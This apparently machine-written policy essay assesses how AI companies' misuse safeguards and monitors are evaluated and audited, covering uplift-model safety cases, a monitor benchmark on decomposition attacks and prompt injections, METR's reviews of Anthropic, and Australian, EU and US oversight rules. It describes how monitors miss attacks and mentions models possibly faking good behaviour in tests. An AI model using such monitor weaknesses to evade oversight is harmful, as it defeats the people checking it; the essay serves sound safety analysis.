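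Some jailbreaks will get past these repairs, so the company keeps testing after release and promises to correct any dangerous rise in risk within a month, by restricting access if necessary. Clymer and colleagues simulated a jailbreak that suddenly defeated every safeguard. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because attackers still needed time to prepare.

A month would be much too slow for an attack that takes a few days. Clymer and colleagues leave such attacks as an open problem. Their method is also hard to apply when a few answers are enough to do serious harm, or when there are too many ways to cause it for any set of test requests to represent them all.

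### What the UK guidance asks for

The safety case builds on guidance that AISI published in February 2025. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to take five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards, including those that block harmful answers, those that keep attackers off the service and those that keep the other safeguards working.
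3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are good enough, and have outsiders either collect some of it or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because people will find new jailbreaks.
5. Explain why the evidence and the plan are sufficient, show this explanation to relevant outsiders and consider publishing a redacted version.

AISI also provides a template of questions for developers to answer. The guidance is voluntary, and its five steps don't include a maximum level of risk. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the safety case as one way to connect test results to such a limit.

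The first step alone would improve on much of what companies publish. A company can break a promise to stop novices from getting help with a particular attack, whereas no number of banned accounts would count as a failure. But the examples of evidence in AISI's summary are all tests of safeguards, so a developer could follow the guidance without measuring how much misuse remains on its service.

### A benchmark for misuse monitors

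A company making a safety case also needs to know how well its monitors work. In October 2026, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi) tested 17 kinds of monitor on about 6,200 artificial records of AI agents at work. An agent is a model that can use tools such as email.

The benchmark covers two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in material the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows it.

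The researchers also checked whether each monitor raised its first flag at a useful time. In one record, the agent commits at message 25 to sending a phishing email, collects passwords from the replies, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A first flag counts as timely if it comes between those two messages, because after message 68 the attacker already has the data.

The table gives results for four monitors that ran on Google's Gemma 4 model. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that the monitor wrongly flagged at most 10% of harmless records.

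| What the monitor judges | Decomposition attacks flagged | Flagged at the right time | Prompt injections flagged | Flagged at the right time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 96% | 17% | Could not meet the 10% limit | – |
| The agent's latest action, in light of the whole conversation | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
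| Suspicious passages that it first extracts | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

The monitor that judged the whole conversation did best at catching decomposition attacks but performed close to chance on prompt injections. In the prompt injection test, the harmless records also contained a malicious instruction, which the agent ignored, and this monitor reacted to the instruction whether or not the agent obeyed it. A company that tested its monitor on only one kind of attack could badly misjudge how well it works.

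The poor timing on decomposition attacks is less worrying than it looks, because almost all the badly timed flags came too early. The researchers examined 21 of them and found that 18 concerned preparation, such as drafting the phishing email. A company would probably want a flag at that point in a catastrophic attack.

The 10% limit on false alarms is a bigger problem. It would allow a million false alarms on a service with 10 million harmless conversations. When the researchers lowered the limit to 2%, five of the six combinations of Gemma's three main monitors and the two attacks could meet it only by flagging nothing. High detection rates on this benchmark therefore don't show that a monitor could find rare crimes among ordinary users.

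The records are also artificial, since one model wrote all the agents' messages and invented the results of their actions. Real attackers would adapt to the monitor.

### Flags on requests the model would refuse

As a control, the researchers copied harmful records up to the agent's first harmful step and then had the agent refuse to take it. Flagging one of these copies prevents no harm, since the agent refuses anyway. But on most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of the copies. The monitor that judged the whole conversation usually flagged more than 80%, often treating the refusal as a sign of wrongdoing.

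The share of a monitor's flags that fall on requests the model would have refused anyway depends on how often the model refuses. Suppose users make 1,000 harmful requests, and the model would refuse 900 of them. If the monitor flags 40% of those 900 and 94% of the other 100, it raises 454 flags, of which 360 (79%) are on requests the model would have refused. A company that reported 454 prevented attacks would overstate the monitor's contribution almost fivefold.

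A flag on a request the model has already refused may still be useful, because the user may try again elsewhere, and the flag can help staff decide whether to ban them or call the police. But it should count as help in finding a dangerous user, not as a blocked attack, since the refusal had already stopped the request. The uplift model avoids this double counting because testers face refusals and monitors together, and the company measures the total delay they cause.

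### Evaluations of companies' own monitors

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared commercial monitoring products with general-purpose models that were simply asked whether a prompt was harmful. GPT-4 caught about 87% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones, while NeMo, the best of the specialized products, wrongly flagged about 19%. GPT-4 had an advantage because it had helped label the prompts. Neither this study nor the one by Pramod and colleagues tested an AI company's working safety system.

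Mariaccia and colleagues could not access the monitoring systems that companies like Anthropic build for themselves, and wrote that there were no public evaluations of these systems. This slightly overstated the case even then, since they also mention favorable results from Anthropic's tests of its own classifiers. OpenAI has since published scores for its misuse monitor on examples it chose itself.

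Outsiders have also begun to test some internal systems. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluation group METR found several previously unknown weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, but that monitoring covers AI agents rather than customers. In July 2026, AISI described early lessons from trying to defeat AI companies' internal monitors.

The 2025 finding still largely holds for the monitoring of ordinary users. No outsider appears to have published how many violations a major AI company's own system catches and how many innocent users it flags. A company's safety case can therefore include claims about its monitor that nobody else has checked.

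### Guessed inputs and unrealistic testers

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". In their example safety case, several claims rest only on "expert assessment", including the claim that the test requests represent what attackers would ask. Because a figure like $32.5 million looks precise, readers may mistake such guesses for measurements.

A company can also adjust the model's inputs to get the answer it wants. If it halves its estimates of the number of attempts, the damage and all the chances of success, the estimated added risk falls to an eighth. Each change might look reasonable by itself. To prevent this, independent experts could set the estimates for the number of attempts and the damage before anyone sees the results of the safeguard tests.

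The model also leaves out some ways AI can increase harm, because it holds the number of attempts and the damage per success constant. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models hacking in a similar way but also estimates whether AI lets attackers launch more attacks or target larger and better-defended victims. Clymer and colleagues' model would therefore probably underestimate the added risk from hackers.

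Testers differ from attackers in ways that could push the estimate in either direction. Professional testers should find weaknesses faster than novices do, and they can work without fearing arrest. But a determined attacker may keep trying for longer than a paid tester and can copy jailbreaks that others have published. In December 2025, CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reported that AISI's testers had found ways around every system they tested, although finding a general jailbreak no longer took only minutes. That is good evidence of progress, but the delay applies only to the first person who finds the jailbreak, because others can copy it until the company fixes the weakness.

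Researchers who measure uplift directly face similar problems. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that results depend on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they attempt. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers can judge an attack plan but can never let anyone carry it out.

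These are good reasons to distrust the model's final figure, but companies would still be guessing without the model. A company that releases an assistant is assuming that few enough people will misuse it successfully. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found "important evidence gaps" about how well safeguards work in the real world, partly because models change too quickly for anyone to collect systematic data. Companies will have to rely on guesses for some time, and outsiders can challenge only the ones that are written down.

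For example, one claim in the safety case is that the model behaves in tests as it does in normal use. Part of the evidence is that language models did not seem able to fake good behavior reliably enough to pass safety tests. That was reasonable to write in May 2025, but a company using the same argument for a newer model would have to check it again.

A company should also publish its estimate as a range, and claim to be under its limit only if that would still be true with its least certain input ten times worse. The company in the invented example would fail this test, because its added risk could be $325 million. It would have to strengthen its safeguards or find better evidence about the number of attempts, which could come from police records. If it had assumed ten attempts a year and police arrested 25 people for preparing such attacks, the assumption would clearly be wrong. The same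 arrests would not clearly disprove a claim that attempts are "rare", so the company should state a number.

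## Reviews by outsiders with access to company evidence

Much of the evidence in a company's safety case is visible only to the company. Outsiders have begun to see some of it when a company invites them in, a regulator orders the company to answer questions, or the law requires an audit.

An outsider with access to a company's evidence can audit its process, its accuracy or its outcomes. If a company reports banning 50,000 accounts for fraud, a process auditor checks whether staff followed the company's rules when they closed those accounts. An accuracy auditor checks whether the number is correct. An outcome auditor tries to find out whether fewer people lost money to fraud. A company can do well on the first two audits while its users defraud as many people as before.

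### What METR saw at Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One section covered misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Anthropic also gave the evaluation group METR its internal version of the report. METR gave its verdict in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

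METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But it thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If the risk is low because models have limited capabilities, it will rise as they improve, even if the safeguards stay as good.

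Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version. After seeing them, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Like the monitoring METR tested in March, this system monitors Anthropic's own AI agents, not its customers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes it in an appendix on internal usage. METR's finding shows that Anthropic's public evidence about one monitoring system was too reassuring. It is not evidence that Anthropic misses more fraudsters than it admits, but it is a good reason for outsiders to examine the system that monitors customers.

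### Who chose the evidence

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal report and described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions. METR says it changed none of its conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments.

Reviewers who see only what a company has written up can't tell what it left out. Suppose a company has tested its monitor 40 times, and the monitor caught 60% of violations on average. If the company's report describes only the ten best tests, which averaged 85%, a reviewer could check every figure in the report and still overestimate how many violations the monitor catches. To find the other 30 tests, the reviewer would need to search the company's records or question its staff.

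Anthropic has since offered METR that kind of access, announcing in October that a team would get "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Сизов (2026) describes the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

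In November, METR published two documents based on extensive access. They are about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research rather than about monitoring, but they show how much access can matter. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

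The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. It had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, although the categories it had announced three weeks earlier were far narrower. The two may have agreed on separate terms for this assessment.

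The October review wasn't more open than the November assessment, even though it had no redactions and the November assessment had many. For the October review, METR had seen much less that Anthropic might want to hide. Knowing whether the redacted evidence affected the reviewer's conclusions is more useful than counting the redactions, and METR was allowed to say whether it did.

Reviewers can also show how a company's response changed their opinion. In May, METR (2026) published both the original and an updated version of its review of part of Anthropic's previous risk report. METR recommended the original, in which it judged the report as first received.

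Voluntary reviews cover only companies that agree to be examined. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot assessment of their internal AI agents described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but a company with worse safeguards could have declined.

### Australia's legal notices

On October 16, 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, sent legal notices to four companies that offer AI companions, which are chatbots marketed as friends or romantic partners. The companies had to explain how they had protected children between July and September 2025. eSafety published the answers in 2026 in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*.

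The table shows how many trust and safety staff each company had, and the share of its AI models on which it checked for new child abuse material. It leaves out models that eSafety thought didn't need such checks.

| Service | Dedicated staff | Models with user prompts checked | Models with outputs checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 37 | 100% | 100% |
| Chai | 6.5 | 50%, plus 17% checked by a partner | 67% |
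| Chub AI | 0 | 56% | 0% |
| Nomi | 0 | 67% | 50% |

These answers are good evidence that some controls did not exist, because a company gains nothing by telling a regulator that it has no safety staff or doesn't check what its chatbot produces. Nomi's report of zero safety staff is less damning because the company had only seven employees and said they spent some of their time on safety. Without the notices, the public would probably not have learned that Chub AI checked none of its outputs.

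The answers are weaker evidence that the other controls existed, because eSafety did no technical tests or independent research to verify the answers. They are no evidence that the controls worked, because even a three-word blocklist would count as a check on prompts. Chub AI's only check for new child abuse material was a list of banned words and phrases.

The share of models checked can also differ greatly from the share of conversations checked. Nomi checked prompts for pornography on half of its models, but not on its proprietary model. If that model handled 90% of conversations, Nomi would have checked at most 10% of them.

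eSafety did ask how often the companies' tools were wrong. Chub AI didn't know. Nomi had once had figures for some tools but no longer recorded them. Chai rated its error rates as high, medium or low. Character.AI said that it measured prevalence, precision and recall instead, and these are the right things to measure, but eSafety published no results and did not comment on how well any of the tools worked. Its next notice could ask for precision and recall, along with the size of the sample and how the company drew it.

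Some of the findings conflict. eSafety writes in one place that Nomi did not check outputs for self-harm on 17% of its models, and in another that the figure was 83%. eSafety also lists Chai among the companies that did not direct users to help when they wrote about self-harm, although Chai said its replacement model gave these users "resources and de-escalation". A tester could settle this in an afternoon by writing to the chatbot about self-harm.

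Even at a well-staffed company, a control can fail unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security professionals, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which affected its assessment of chemical and biological risks. If a regulator had asked during those months whether Anthropic used classifiers against chemical and biological misuse, Anthropic could have truthfully answered yes.

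### What changed after the notices

The companies made several changes after hearing from eSafety. Chai stopped offering free access in Australia, Character.AI introduced age checks and ended chats for Australians under 18, and Nomi said it had improved its detection of child abuse and self-harm material. The notices may have prompted some of these changes, though the companies were also facing new Australian rules on age-restricted material that took effect in March 2026.

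Chub AI blocked all Australian users on October 1, two weeks before the formal notices, so the notice can't have caused the block, though eSafety says the decision came while it was engaging with companies about the rules. The block may have had little effect on determined users, because Chub AI had previously told Australians who searched for restricted companions to use a VPN, which hides a user's location.

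eSafety has a better way to find out whether children are safer. In 2026 it surveyed 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, and 79% had used an AI companion or a general assistant. Of those, 3% said that one had suggested it was okay to do something that might hurt them. That would be about 60,000 children nationwide.

Repeating the survey would measure outcomes without relying on the companies' answers. eSafety would need to ask about such experiences in the past year, because the share of children who have ever had one can stay high long after chatbots improve. It would also need a larger sample, because with about 1,540 users in each survey, a fall from 3% to 2% could be due to chance.

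### Reporting and audits in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires Anthropic and OpenAI to publish figures on content moderation at least once a year, including indicators of how accurate their automated systems are. In its first report, which covers May to December 2025, Anthropic warns that the EU's standard templates are "not always suitable" for a service like Claude. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* uses the same templates and covers ChatGPT Search. The shared format makes the figures easier to compare, but the act requires an outside audit of them only for very large services.

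On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). A search engine qualifies if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million. OpenAI must meet its new duties by the end of December 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). It will have to assess the risks its service creates, reduce them, and pay for an independent audit every year. The Commission did not designate Claude that day.

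Article 37 of the act requires auditors to check whether the company met its obligations. This is mostly a process audit. For example, the auditors check whether OpenAI carried out a risk assessment and whether the assessment covered the right risks. They also check the accuracy of the moderation figures to some extent, because the company is obliged to publish them.

Article 35 of the act requires measures against risks to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", so an auditor has to do more than confirm that a measure exists. This is a small step toward an outcome audit, but the company doesn't have to show that harm fell, and an auditor might accept good results on a test set instead.

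The audits may also leave out most of what a monitoring program does. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the new duties apply to ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission begins to supervise the service. If the auditors read the scope narrowly, they could ignore cases in which a user plans an attack with ChatGPT without searching the web. The first audit is unlikely to be public before late 2027.

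The Commission has stronger powers under a different law, the AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or through experts it appoints, and restrict a model's sale in the EU. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents.

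These powers could fix the main weakness of the Australian notices, because the Commission doesn't have to take a company's word for what its safeguards do. But they only allow the Commission to investigate and don't require regular audits. The law is also mainly about models, so the Commission could test whether a model helps with an attack much more easily than it could find out how many banned users return.

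### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer could comply by stating that none were involved. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. Neither law, as enacted, requires an outside audit.

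Both laws also focus on catastrophes, which California defines as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Most of the scams, stalking and violence that monitoring programs look for fall below that level, so a company could follow its framework fully without publishing anything about them.

### The White House Accord's auditors

On September 29, 2026, six US companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes hiring outside auditors (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

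By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline. A company can therefore keep its promise by signing a contract. The auditors may also start before there are standards to audit against, and the eventual standards will be the company's own. If a company's standard is to review flagged accounts within a week, an auditor could confirm that it meets that standard even if most scammers need only two days.

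"Model safety" could also mean only the model's own behavior, in which case the auditors might never look at bans, appeals or referrals to police. Anthropic may not need to hire anyone new to meet the accord, since it describes the accord as a pledge to work with "auditors or evaluators" and already works with METR and two other evaluators.

| Arrangement | Was the process followed? | Are the numbers accurate? | Did harm fall? |
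|---|---|---|---|
| Australian notices | Companies must answer, but eSafety didn't verify the answers | Same | Not required |
| EU moderation reports | Companies must describe their process | Companies must publish figures | Not required |
| EU audits of very large services | Yes | Yes, for required figures | Measures must be "effective", but no measured fall is required |
| EU AI Act | The Commission may investigate | The Commission may investigate | Not required |
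| California and New York laws | Companies must follow their own frameworks, with no outside audit | No outside audit | Not required |
| White House Accord | Depends on the auditor's contract | Depends on the auditor's contract | Not required |

EY's opinion on Meta's prevalence figures was an accuracy audit that Meta itself arranged. None of the arrangements in the table requires a company to show that its monitoring reduced harm. This is partly reasonable, because a company can't control how many people attempt fraud, and a law that punished it whenever fraud rose would be unfair. But regulators could require companies to measure and publish the effect of their monitoring without punishing them for bad results.

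### Whether the auditors are independent

Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in, or depend on, the company they evaluate. Critics think METR is still too close to Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has.

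The last objection is the strongest. The board that reviewed the NSA's phone records program was a government agency with access to classified files, and the NSA could not replace it with a friendlier one. Anthropic, by contrast, could end its arrangement with METR. The social ties are also a concern, but METR has published findings that were awkward for Anthropic, including METR's low opinion of the evidence on misalignment. A reviewer that only wanted to please the company would not have written that, though a more distant one might have been harsher.

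How auditors are chosen, paid and checked can change what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the auditors' measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

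The six companies in the accord will hire their own auditors, much as the Gujarat plants did before the experiment. The Digital Services Act has some protections, such as a ban on fees that depend on the audit's result, but the company still chooses and pays its auditor. A central fund to pay auditors would be easy to set up for six companies. Repeating the measurements would be harder than in Gujarat, because two people can read the same conversation and disagree about whether it breaks a rule.

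### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 AI companies on how well they had kept the commitments they made from 2023 onward. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was about 50%. On protecting their models from theft, the companies averaged 17%. The researchers could count only what companies had disclosed, so some may have kept promises without saying so. This lack of disclosure is itself a problem for promises about security and auditing, because outsiders can't rely on promises they can't check.

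In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and by mid-October it had begun to do so. The promise was specific, and METR would have known if Anthropic had broken it. The promise to hire an auditor by December 31 is equally easy to check, but the companies have made no checkable promise about what the auditor will examine or publish.

### Terms for an audit of user monitoring

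The companies could still put those terms in the auditors' contracts. Each contract should state that the audit covers the monitoring of users, set a date for publishing the results, and let the auditor say whether redactions affected the conclusions.

The auditor should test important controls on dates the company doesn't know in advance. If someone had sent Anthropic's classifiers suitable test requests every month, the gap that lasted eleven months would probably have lasted about one month.

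An auditor can't find the fraudsters a company overlooked by checking its list of bans, so the auditor also needs evidence from outside. Suppose banks and police supply 100 accounts they linked to fraud without the company's help, and the company had already banned 35 of them. Its recall for these cases is 35%, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Frauds that banks and police notice may be easier or harder to detect than others, so this recall wouldn't apply to all fraud. But the company couldn't improve the figure by choosing which cases to show the auditor.
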